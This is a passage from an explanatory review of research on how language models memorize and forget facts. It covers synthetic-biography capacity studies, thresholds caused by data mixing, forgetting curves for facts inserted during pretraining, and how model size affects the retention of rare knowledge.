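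None of these checks measures how often a fact appeared in training. Researchers could apply both the K-FAC edit and ordinary compression to OLMo-2 and count how often each fact appears in its public training text. Facts about invented people would make the test even cleaner, because the researcher controls how often each fact appears and can calculate the success rate of blind guessing from the number of possible answers.

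## Synthetic biographies: how many exposures a fact needs

With real text, nobody knows exactly how often a model has seen a fact. Counts of passages that mention both the subject and the answer include some that don't state the fact, and a model may guess the answer from a name or a related fact. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing people. A program gives each person a random name, birth date, employer and other details, and turns these into sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is St. Louis, MO." Because every value is random, a model can't infer one fact from another, and the success rate of blind guessing is known. The researchers also control each fact's exposures, the number of times the model sees it in training.

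### Counting knowledge in bits

Specifying one of K equally likely values takes log₂K bits, so a birth city drawn from 200 takes log₂200 ≈ 7.64 bits. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used biographies with the following contents.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
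| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines the city. The model must also learn which of the 160 million possible names are in the set. In a set of N people, each name adds log₂(160 million/N) bits, or about 7.3 bits when N is one million.

A model can also store part of a fact. If it gives the correct birth city a probability of p, it has stored 7.64 + log₂p bits of the fact. This amount is zero at p = 1/200 (a blind guess), 6.64 bits at p = 0.5, and the full 7.64 bits at p = 1. Adding up the bits for all facts and dividing by the number of weights gives the model's capacity in bits per parameter.

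### Capacity at 1,000 and 100 exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models with one million to 500 million parameters on 10,000 to 10 million biographies. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models that had to store at most 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly all the facts. After only 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

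At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store 200 million bits, enough for about 3.8 million biographies, including names. At 1 bit per parameter, it can store about 1.85 million biographies. These totals assume complete biographies, but an overloaded model may store partial information about many more people.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model stores rare knowledge, seen only 100 times, at 1 bit per parameter, half the rate for common knowledge. But all the facts in each experiment were equally frequent, so the result means that 100 exposures are too few to fill a model's capacity. It doesn't mean that a rare fact takes up twice as many weights as a common one in the same model.

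The number of wordings had little effect on capacity but a large effect on whether the model could answer questions. In the main experiments, each of a person's biographies used newly chosen sentence templates in a new order. Capacity was only slightly lower when each person had a single biography repeated 1,000 times. But Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that a model trained on such fixed biographies could recite them but answer almost no questions about them, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. Similarly, a model trained on the 800 copies of the valve maker's press release could end up able to complete the release but unable to say who runs the company.

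They also trained models without MLP layers. At 1,000 exposures, these models stored as many bits per parameter as ordinary ones, so attention layers can hold facts without MLP layers. At 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, so MLP layers seem to help a model learn from fewer exposures. These results compare separately trained models, so they don't show how a single model divides common and rare facts between its attention and MLP layers.

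### Exposures in low-quality data

Most web text contains few facts that anyone will ask about. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven eighths of the training tokens from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model saw each biography only once or twice, if at all. They measured capacity for the remaining, useful biographies.

| Other seven eighths of the training text | Exposures to useful facts | Capacity compared with 100 exposures and no other text |
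|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 2 times lower |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 300 | Equal |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | Equal |

The model learned almost nothing about the 100 million people, yet their biographies greatly slowed its learning about everyone else. Text about 1,000 people who appeared very often did not have this effect, probably because a model soon predicts such text well and then hardly changes its weights in response. The marker was a special token at the start of each useful biography, comparable to the name of a trustworthy website. It worked even though the model was not told in advance what the token meant.

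So how much a model learns from 100 exposures to a fact can vary widely, depending on the rest of the training text. This is one reason counts of a fact's mentions in two training sets are hard to compare.

### A plateau before the first facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model as it trained on biographies. In most experiments, they trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 people. Training lasted 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 biographies per person. They set aside some of each person's sentence templates for testing, so the model had to recall facts in wordings it had not seen for that person.

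The model learned in three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned which attribute values exist, such as the names of universities, and how common each one is, but nothing about individuals. In the second, its performance plateaued at the level of a model that knows only these general statistics. In the third, it began to link people to their own attributes.

The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each person appears half as often, so the model left the plateau after roughly the same number of exposures per person.

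During the plateau, the model was learning where to attend. To predict someone's university, it has to use the person's name, but in the first phase it attended mainly to the words that indicate the kind of attribute. Nichani and colleagues found a similar stage in their simplified transformer. Zucchet and colleagues tested the importance of attention by training a new model with attention patterns copied from different points in an earlier run. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps slowed learning more than an untrained model's patterns did.

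After the plateau, a model can learn facts from far fewer than 100 exposures. Zucchet and colleagues trained the same kind of model on about 25 biographies for each of 83,000 people, and it got 97.7% of attributes right. This is consistent with the results of Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured how much a model can hold when it is nearly full. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, the attributes of all 83,000 people take up only about 0.11 bits per parameter, excluding names, and a model with that much free space needs fewer exposures per fact.

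### Uneven numbers of exposures

Zucchet and colleagues also made some people more common than others, giving the i-th person a frequency proportional to i^−α. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. The more common people appear often enough for the model to learn quickly where to attend, and it can then use the same attention patterns for everyone. But an uneven distribution also leaves fewer exposures for rare people, so learning all the facts takes longer. The best α was higher when training was short or the population large, because the plateau then took up more of the training time.

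Changing the distribution during training worked even better. In one experiment with 128,000 people, the model trained on biographies of only some of them at first and all of them later. It reached 94.9% accuracy with an average of 16 biographies per person. Training on only 83,000 people throughout would have given 63.3% accuracy on the full population.

Another run trained a single model on both common and rare people. Of 128,000 people, 8,000 were "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. The training settings imply about 89 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of each other person. After this training, the model correctly recalled the celebrities' attributes but only about 50% of the others'. Further training on the rarer people raised this to almost 70% without a sudden loss of other knowledge.

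### New people damage old memories

Fine-tuning the model on people it had never seen caused much more damage. Within a few hundred steps, its recall of facts about the original 64,000 people collapsed, although it had learned hardly anything about the new ones. The collapse was worse when the fine-tuning data included more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

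The collapse may be connected to the model's overconfidence about people outside its training data. As soon as the model had learned facts about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people, though with less confidence than for those it had been trained on. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar people therefore starts with large errors and large changes to the weights. These gradient updates interfere with nearly everything the model has stored.

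Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the damage is mainly in the MLP layers because the attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and because a small MLP with no attention layers showed the same collapse when they trained it on 8,192 random key-value pairs and then on new ones. Neither result rules out damage to the attention layers, since their value and output matrices can also store facts and could change while the attention patterns stay stable. A more direct test would be to put the original MLP weights back into the fine-tuned model and measure how much recall returns.

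### Thresholds when biographies compete with web text

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns biographies alongside every other kind of text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people with educational web pages. They varied model size and the mixing ratio, which is the share of training tokens that came from biographies.

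Recall changed abruptly with both mixing ratio and model size. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with biographies of 320,000 people, recalled almost nothing at mixing ratios up to 0.25 and began to improve steadily only above 0.3. For a model with 410 million parameters and biographies of 1.28 million people, recall stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. At a fixed ratio, recall was close to zero for small models and jumped above 60% once the model was large enough.

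Longer training did not help at low ratios. Gu and colleagues extended training of the smaller model to 512 billion tokens at a ratio of 0.2, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but recall stayed near zero. Assuming a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, the model had ample room for all the biographies. Many exposures are therefore not always enough for a model to learn a fact.

Gu and colleagues explain this with the best use of a limited capacity of M bits. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity as

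L(M) = C + A·M^−α

where C, A and α are constants. Using one more bit for web text lowers the loss by about αA·M^−(α+1). Using that bit for a fact lowers the loss by one bit whenever the fact comes up, so by f on average, where f is the fact's frequency. The fact is worth storing only if

f > αA·M^−(α+1)

All the invented people were equally common, so their facts all crossed this threshold together. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so using more capacity on web text helps less, and rarer facts become worth storing. The formula leaves out the mixing ratio's small effect on the weight of the web text.

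To test the formula, they trained models on biographies of 10,000 people, some of whom appeared more often than others, and looked for the frequency below which accuracy fell under 80%. The formula predicts that this threshold falls about 19-fold when the model is ten times as large, while the measured trend corresponds to a 14-fold fall. They found a similar trend on PopQA for the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using page views as a proxy for frequency, although the slope differed between model families.

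The theory also implies that removing some people from the training data can increase the number a model learns. When the 410-million-parameter model was trained on all 1.28 million people, its accuracy was close to zero. Keeping a quarter of the people raised accuracy across the full set to 23.5%, so the model learned nearly everyone who remained. Keeping 56.25% gave the best result, 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% returned accuracy to near zero because each person again appeared too rarely.

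In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, by contrast, more exposures largely made up for the low-quality data. The difference may be due to the kind of competing text. Biographies of 100 million people who hardly ever recur mainly slow down learning, because a model gains little by using its capacity to store them. Web text contains so many useful patterns that learning them can keep that capacity occupied.

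Such sharp thresholds could produce the gradual rise in recall that Christoph and colleagues found across frequency buckets. A bucket of real facts mixes easy and difficult ones in many formats. If each fact has its own threshold, average recall will rise gradually even though single facts are learned abruptly. Gu and colleagues likewise expect jumps to be less visible in varied data such as Wikipedia.

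### More people, later answers

The number of stored facts can also affect how early in its computation a model produces an answer. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied models that run the same block of 11 layers four or eight times. They trained a small linear decoder to read the answer from the model's vectors after each loop, and counted the bits it could read in the same way as stored bits, so 7.64 bits meant perfect knowledge of a city drawn from 200.

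The final number of readable bits was almost the same for 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 people, at about 95% to 97% of the maximum. But the answers became readable later when the model had stored more people. Models with four loops reached 95% of their final score after about 2.0, 3.0 and 3.8 loops. Models with eight loops reached it after about 3.8, 5.5 and 6.7 loops.

Every loop uses the same weights, so a later answer can't mean that the fact is stored in a later layer. The delay also depended on how Massoli and colleagues trained the models. When they penalized errors after every loop instead of only after the last, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations they tested. The study varied the number of people, not how often each one appeared in training. Still, if tracing experiments found that rare facts were readable only in later layers of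 an ordinary transformer, the reason might be that the model needs more computation to retrieve them, rather than that they are stored there.

### Capacity for random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity by training models on text with no facts or patterns. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits it would take to write down each string using the trained model's predictions. If a string takes only 204 bits, for example, the model has memorized the other 500.

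They trained GPT-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The total memorized rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorized about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete strings. When the set was too large for a model to memorize completely, the model memorized part of every string rather than some strings in full. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision doubled the storage for each weight but raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

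Here too, the model needed many exposures to reach its capacity. After training on eight million strings and seeing each about 250 times, it had memorized only about 55% as much in total as it did on smaller sets. Morris and colleagues expected the total to keep rising with further training.

The figure of 3.6 bits is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's lower one, because they counted only names and attributes, while a model trained on biographies also has to store how the sentences are built. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

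### Why rare words are memorized more

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, where a model can predict much of a passage without having memorized it. To exclude what it could predict that way, they compared the trained model with a reference model that had seen far more text, and counted only the bits that the trained model saved beyond the reference as memorized. As the training set grew, this memorization increased until the model's capacity was full, then declined as the model began to learn general patterns instead.

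They then asked which passages a 20-million-parameter model had memorized most after training on more text than it could hold. They scored each passage by how rare its words were in the training set. Among passages memorized at all, rarer words correlated strongly with more memorization. Of the 20 most memorized passages, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, though the training set was mostly English. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. The researchers had removed all duplicates from the training set, so repetition can't explain these results.

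This is compatible with the weak recall of rare facts, because memorized bits and correct answers measure different things. Suppose the reference model already gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 after "The capital of Poland is", and the trained model gives it 0.99. The trained model answers correctly but has memorized only log₂(0.99/0.95) = 0.06 bits. For the surname of the valve maker's chief executive, the reference model might give 0.001 and the trained model 0.03. That is 4.9 bits, over 80 times as many, but the trained model could still answer wrongly, because a more common surname could easily have a probability above 0.03.

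The counts differ because they use different baselines. Allen-Zhu and Li measure against a blind guess, so a well-known fact such as a country's capital counts in full. The same fact counts for almost nothing in Morris and colleagues' measure, which subtracts what a good model would predict anyway. When Ghosh and colleagues switched to a counterfactual definition of memorization, rare strings moved ahead of common ones for the same reason.

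An unusual passage is also easier to retrieve because it overlaps with few others. In a mostly English training set, a single Japanese character can be enough to retrieve the rest of its passage. By contrast, a question about the valve maker shares nearly all its words with questions about other companies. Reciting a Japanese sentence also doesn't show that a model could answer an English question about it, and Morris and colleagues tested only memorization of the text itself. Their rare passages contained unusual vocabulary, but the model saw them about as often as every other passage.

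### Where invented people differ from real ones

The synthetic biographies state each fact outright, in one of a few sentence templates. Only about a third of the joint mentions in Kandpal and colleagues' sample stated the fact outright, so 25 exposures in a synthetic dataset could correspond to 75 or more joint mentions on the web, in a much wider range of wordings.

Assigning values at random also removes the connections between real facts, so synthetic biographies are a better model for learning who runs a company than for learning a person's nationality, which related facts can help predict. The invented people have common first names and surnames, so these experiments don't measure how hard it is to learn an unfamiliar name.

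The experiments also provide little evidence about where a model stores rare facts in its weights. Zucchet and colleagues trained the same model on people who appeared often and people who appeared rarely, but did not compare which layers held facts about each group. Allen-Zhu and Li changed the layers but gave all useful facts the same number of exposures. Deleting parts of a model trained on both celebrities and ordinary people would combine the two approaches.

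Even the ordinary people in that dataset appeared about 11 times each, while the valve maker's chief executive is mentioned only twice. With 64,000 people and 128 biographies per step, each person appears about once every 500 steps, always alongside other biographies. In real pretraining, hundreds of billions of tokens on other subjects may separate the directory entry from the newspaper article.

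## Facts inserted during pretraining: learning and forgetting

After training on the directory entry about the valve maker, a model may process hundreds of billions of other tokens before it reaches the newspaper article. To find out how much the model retains from the first exposure over that span, researchers insert new material into a real pretraining run. They load a saved version of a partly trained model and its optimizer state, then continue training on the original text in its original order. At chosen steps, they replace part of a batch with a passage about something the model has never seen. They record the log probability of the passage's answers after each step, which shows the effect of a single exposure.

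*Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) had already plotted forgetting curves for models that learned groups of facts one after another. A year later, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts step by step through ordinary pretraining. They resumed the training of OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. (They are a different group from the one that tested TrackStar.)

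### A jump after each exposure, then a decline

GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, with 15 test sentences for each. Five were copied from the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required combining several of its statements. Forty of the passages appeared in the model's training data ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. Another 40 appeared in ten different paraphrases at the same interval, and the last 40 appeared only once.

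After each exposure, the log probability of the answers jumped, peaking within 50 steps. The peak comes late because the optimizer averages recent gradients, so one batch influences many later steps. The log probability then declined as training continued on other text, but some of the gain remained at the next exposure, which added to it.

The jump was largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined statements. It was larger in the seven-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but it did not grow with further pretraining. A model trained on 170 billion tokens gained about as much from an exposure as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

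*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) found that models from the later stages of pretraining acquired the least new knowledge. In models from the final stage, facts inserted only once ended up less probable than before the insertion. These results may still be compatible with the earlier one, because they measure what remains after training on other text, while the jump measures only the immediate gain.

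To describe forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (log probability at t − log probability before the first exposure) / (peak − log probability before the first exposure)

If the log probability of an answer rose from −7 to −5 and then fell to −6, R would be 50%. Plotted against the logarithm of t, R fell along a nearly straight line:

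R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂/t₁)

The reported values make sense only with base-10 logarithms, so a is the share of the gain that the model loses each time t grows tenfold. The table gives the values for the seven-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, along with the point where each line reaches zero, converted from logarithms into tokens.

| Test sentence | Loss per tenfold increase, identical copies | Loss per tenfold increase, paraphrases | Gain reaches zero, identical copies | Gain reaches zero, paraphrases |
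|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 25 points | 21 points | 105 billion tokens | 234 billion tokens |
| Paraphrased | 25 points | 23 points | 95 billion tokens | 87 billion tokens |
| Combined statements | 20 points | 15 points | 209 billion tokens | 759 billion tokens |

Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases on all three kinds of test sentence, but the model also forgot them faster. About 1,000 steps after the last insertion, the remaining gains were similar for both sets of passages. Chang and colleagues see this as one reason removing duplicates from training text helps. Results were mixed on paraphrased test sentences, which best test whether the model learned the fact rather than its wording. Training on paraphrases delayed the point of complete loss in the earliest and latest of the three model versions tested, but made it come slightly sooner in the middle one.

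### The longest gap between exposures

If the gain from an exposure disappears after 95 billion tokens, a model can't build on it when the next exposure comes later than that. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still accumulate a fact. In a run of two trillion tokens, a fact would need about 21 evenly spaced exposures to stay within a 95-billion-token gap. The valve maker's two mentions would typically be hundreds of billions of tokens apart, so the gain from the first would be gone before the second.

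A fact can be within the threshold and still not accumulate enough improvement to be learned. Suppose every exposure produces the same jump, and each jump fades independently along the fitted line for identical copies and paraphrased sentences. Just before the next exposure, the model would retain about ten jumps' worth of improvement on a fact that appears once per billion tokens, 0.8 of a jump at once per ten billion, and nothing at once per 100 billion. The total stops growing once the oldest jumps have faded completely, so further training at the same frequency would not help. For frequent facts, this final total is roughly proportional to frequency, as in the simplest theory of an outer-product memory.

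But the threshold depends on a long extrapolation. Chang and colleagues followed the models for six to seven billion tokens after the last insertion, and the zero point at 95 billion is about 15 times as far out. On the fitted line, more than a quarter of the gain remained when the measurements ended. The existence of a threshold also depends on the choice of curve. They describe forgetting as a power law, but a straight line against log t is a logarithmic curve, which must eventually cross zero. A true power law, such as R = t^−0.3, shrinks without reaching zero, so some of the gain would always remain. Chang and colleagues caution that the real threshold may differ from their estimates, partly because related or conflicting facts in the training text would change it. They also measured only probabilities, not which answers the model would generate.

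Reducing the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 moved the zero point for the paraphrased sentences from 95 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Chang and colleagues conclude that large batches make more facts learnable. But the smaller batch contains one-sixteenth as many tokens, so the model makes 16 times as many updates per token. This explains most of the difference, because the zero point counted in steps fell only from about 23,000 to 12,000.

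In the single-matrix theory, small batches help rare facts because each example causes a larger step. Small batches did produce larger jumps in the experiment, but the model lost them sooner. R is a share of the jump, so a larger jump that fades faster could still leave more behind after a short gap. The experiment doesn't settle which batch size gives better recall of rare facts at the end of training.

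### Real documents in an official training run

Invented passages about Mars may behave differently from ordinary text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested whether one can tell from a model that it was trained on a particular document. They repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a final stage of 50 billion tokens during which the learning rate falls steadily to zero. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. Nearly all the documents were real papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. The control was the developers' own run, which used the same data in the same order except for the insertions.

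For previously unseen documents inserted once, the log probability per token was 0.0221 higher than for their partners, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is reliable on average, though far too small to identify most individual documents. If the surname of the valve maker's chief executive changed as much as an average token, one exposure would raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.00102. It might change more, because an unexpected token produces a larger gradient, but the study reports averages over whole documents.

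Banaei and colleagues also followed the effect over time, using versions of the model saved every 1,000 steps. After 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 68% of the measured peak remained, falling to 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 steps and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000 steps, or roughly 25 to 34 billion tokens. These percentages are upper limits because the first measurement came almost 500 steps after the insertion on average, when the model had already forgotten part of what it gained. A straight line through the three figures on a logarithmic time scale would reach zero at around 70 billion tokens. This is close to the estimate for invented passages, but the agreement may be partly luck because the two experiments differ in model size, batch size and learning rate.

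None of this forgetting was visible in the finished model. Documents inserted at the beginning and near the end had almost the same effect by then:

| Time of insertion | Peak effect | Share left at the end | Effect left (peak × share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The model saw early documents when the learning rate was high, so it learned them more strongly, but it then had more time to forget them. The two effects happened to cancel under this learning-rate schedule. Researchers who test only a finished model could therefore wrongly conclude that it forgets nothing.

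The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of repetitions. For scientific papers inserted 1, 8 and 32 times, it was 0.023, 0.159 and 0.726, the last of which roughly doubles the probability of each token. Each number of repetitions above one was tested on only about 100 pairs. The effect showed no sign of saturation, which supports the idea that exposures accumulate as long as they come close enough together. With 32 copies, the insertions were on average less than two billion tokens apart.

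### What a small model leaves out

Forgetting depends on model size as well as on the gap between exposures. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model must learn several tasks, each appearing with frequency π. Each task consists of features, which are directions in the input that help predict the right output. Each feature has a strength λ that measures how much it contributes, and all the features are at right angles to each other. A model of width N can represent only N directions, which the tasks must share.

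Each feature that the model leaves out adds its frequency times its strength to the average loss. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility:

u = πλ

Keeping the N features with the largest utilities gives the lowest possible loss. Suppose there are three tasks with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each task has three features with strengths of 1, 1/4 and 1/9.

| Task | Utility of first feature | Utility of second feature | Utility of third feature |
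|---|---|---|---|
| Common (0.6) | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.067 |
| Middle (0.3) | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| Rare (0.1) | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.011 |

A model of width 3 keeps the features with utilities of 0.600, 0.300 and 0.150, and none of the rare task's features. A model of width 4 also keeps the rare task's first feature. A model of width 3 could learn the rare task perfectly if it trained on nothing else, so competition from the other tasks is what keeps the rare task out. More data with the same mixture would not help. Doubling the rare task's frequency to 0.2, and reducing the other two frequencies in proportion, would let the model of width 3 keep the rare task's first feature.

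The result resembles the threshold that Gu and colleagues found for biographies mixed with web text. It also resembles the lower limit of Nichani and colleagues, in which the best memory uses its bits for the most common facts. Huang and colleagues also explain how the competition develops during training.

In their model, common tasks change the weights only to the extent that the network has not yet learned them. A wide network soon represents nearly everything useful about the common tasks, so their gradients become weak. When a batch contains rare examples, the network can store information from them in an unused direction, which later updates mostly don't change.

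A narrow model has no spare direction for a rare task's features. At width 3, a batch of rare examples can push the model towards replacing the common task's second feature with the rare task's first. But the common feature lowers the average loss by 0.150 and the rare one by only 0.100, so the following batches reverse the change. Huang and colleagues prove that a rare feature is secure only if its utility, the amount it lowers the average loss, is at least that of the weakest common feature the model would otherwise keep. At width 4, that common feature has a utility of only 0.075, and the rare feature stays.

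They tested this with a mixture of 32 tasks by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then supplying all the missing examples in one large batch, so the task's overall frequency was the same for every gap. Longer gaps left less of the rare task in models of every width by the end of training, but the decline was much steeper in narrow models. In narrow models, the task's representation rose after each batch and fell almost to zero before the next, while wide models retained enough for the next batch to build on.

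### Rare tasks in OLMo models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, into which they inserted examples of two artificial tasks. In one, 100 randomly chosen tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to predict how two of them compare. The other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible questions, and they kept half for testing. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

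Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could also answer questions they had not trained on. Huang and colleagues also varied the spacing while keeping the number of examples the same, from one example in every batch to 100 examples every 100 batches. The models with longer gaps ended up with a higher loss on the task. A gap of 100 batches is about 420 million tokens, far below the threshold Chang and colleagues estimated, so even a gap that doesn't erase everything can slow learning.

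To look for gradient interference, they compared two gradients in the first MLP layer, the layer with the largest effect on the models' answers to the comparison task. One gradient came from the comparison task as a whole, and the other came from all the unrelated text in a batch. Using only the neurons with the largest gradients, they measured the overlap as the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

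The overlap was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (0.00008 ± 0.02) in the one-billion-parameter model. Unrelated text therefore hardly moved the larger model along the task's direction, whereas in the smaller model its effect along that direction was as large as the task's own. When a batch contained the task, the full gradient's overlap with the task's direction was 0.08 in the one-billion-parameter model.

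The sign of the overlap complicates this explanation. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive overlap means that the unrelated text lowered the task's loss on average. The harm would have to come from the large swings between batches. An overlap near zero doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what it learned, either. The model that Banaei and colleagues studied also has about one billion parameters, and it lost most of the effect of a single document within 34 billion tokens. A step at right angles to a task's gradient can still raise the task's loss if the loss curves upwards in that direction, and the overlap measurement covers only selected neurons in one layer.

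### From inserted tasks to facts

All the examples of a task teach the same rule. Each of the 5,000 comparison questions used in training, for instance, helped the model work out a single hidden order. But a model can learn the name of the valve maker's chief executive only from repetitions of that fact, so the model sizes and frequencies at which OLMo models learned the tasks don't predict when a model will learn a fact.

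Facts should compete for a model's capacity as tasks do. If each arbitrary fact is a task with one feature, and all facts have the same strength, ranking them by utility is the same as ranking them by frequency, so a model that is too small leaves out the rarest facts. Spacing should also affect facts as it does tasks, because the effect requires only that other updates disturb the weights between exposures. But facts in real text share names, relations and wordings, so they violate the theory's assumption that features are at right angles. The rarest task in the experiments also appeared about once every 42 million tokens, tens of thousands of times as often as a fact mentioned twice in a few trillion tokens.

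### When one text changes unrelated answers

Interference also works in the other direction, when a newly learned text affects unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, call this priming. After training on one of their texts, in which people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion.

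They used a language model to write 1,320 texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" and "electrician". They inserted each text separately into 20 to 40 consecutive batches while a model was training on other data. To measure priming, they calculated how many times more probable the keyword had become in unrelated sentences on the same theme.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in the text before training on that text. Priming was common when this probability was below about 0.001, and there was little above that. The pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. It also appears among the 110 texts that share a keyword and were tested with the same unrelated sentences, so it isn't simply a consequence of rare words having more room to rise. Sun and colleagues also rewrote the texts that caused the most priming to make the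 keyword less surprising, which reduced priming in PaLM-2 by a median of 75%.

The surname of an obscure chief executive would fall below this limit, so learning it could make the model more likely to give that name for other companies. An outer-product memory would behave the same way, because storing an answer under a new key also adds that answer to the output for every overlapping key. However, Sun and colleagues used batches of eight examples, so a single text made up an eighth of each update, compared with one part in 2,048 for Chang and colleagues. Three exposures spaced 20 batches apart were enough to produce the pattern, but this is weak evidence about the effect of three exposures in a normal pretraining run.

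Banaei and colleagues did find a spillover in realistic training, though from thousands of documents together. Scientific papers that they never inserted gained 0.042 per token from the model's training on other papers, more than the 0.023 that a paper gained from its own insertion. The spillover was 0.011 for Wikipedia pages and 0.007 for forum posts. Much of it probably reflects vocabulary and style, so a rise in a passage's probability is poor evidence that the model learned the passage's facts.

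Sun and colleagues discovered by accident that most of the priming depended on the very largest weight changes, but memory of the text did not. When they kept only the largest 15% of the changes, the PaLM-2 model retained both the text and the priming. When they instead discarded the largest 8% and kept the rest, the model still remembered the text, but priming fell by a median of 96%. They don't know what causes this difference.

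### Erased or only hidden

A falling probability could mean that later training has overwritten a fact, or that the fact is still in the weights but the model can no longer retrieve it. In *Uncovering Latent Memories*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024) found passages that seemed to be forgotten and later came back. They studied Pythia-1B between steps 10,000 and 20,000 of its training, and also Amber-7B. They selected passages that appeared only once in that period, gave the model the first 32 tokens, and counted how many edits were needed to turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens.

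Most passages were never memorized. For those that were, the number of edits needed fluctuated from one saved version to the next without any overall trend. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at a later step, even though the model had not seen them again.

If later training can make a model recite a passage without showing it the passage again, random changes to the weights might do the same. Duan and colleagues added small random numbers to all the weights of the model from step 10,000, tried 200 variations for each passage and kept the best result. This recovered many of the passages the model would later recite, but not passages it never recited during the period or had not yet seen. The passages that could be recovered also had a much lower loss from the start, so the model already predicted them well and needed only a slight change to produce them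 word for word.

The paper's examples suggest that in some cases the model may instead have learned the text from similar passages. They include the standard wording of a Creative Commons licence, an automatic message from a support channel and a website's disclaimer. Such texts exist in many variants, and the check for repetitions counted only matches of at least 30 tokens within the period studied. This explanation would not apply to an arbitrary name in a newspaper article, which has no such variants.

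The best evidence about real facts comes from fine-tuning. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) selected facts from CounterFact that OLMo 2 1B recalled correctly, then trained the model on documents about invented people. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, as in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. But as the model learned the new facts, its recall of the old ones partly recovered, even though none of them appeared in the new training data. Recall then declined again, more slowly.

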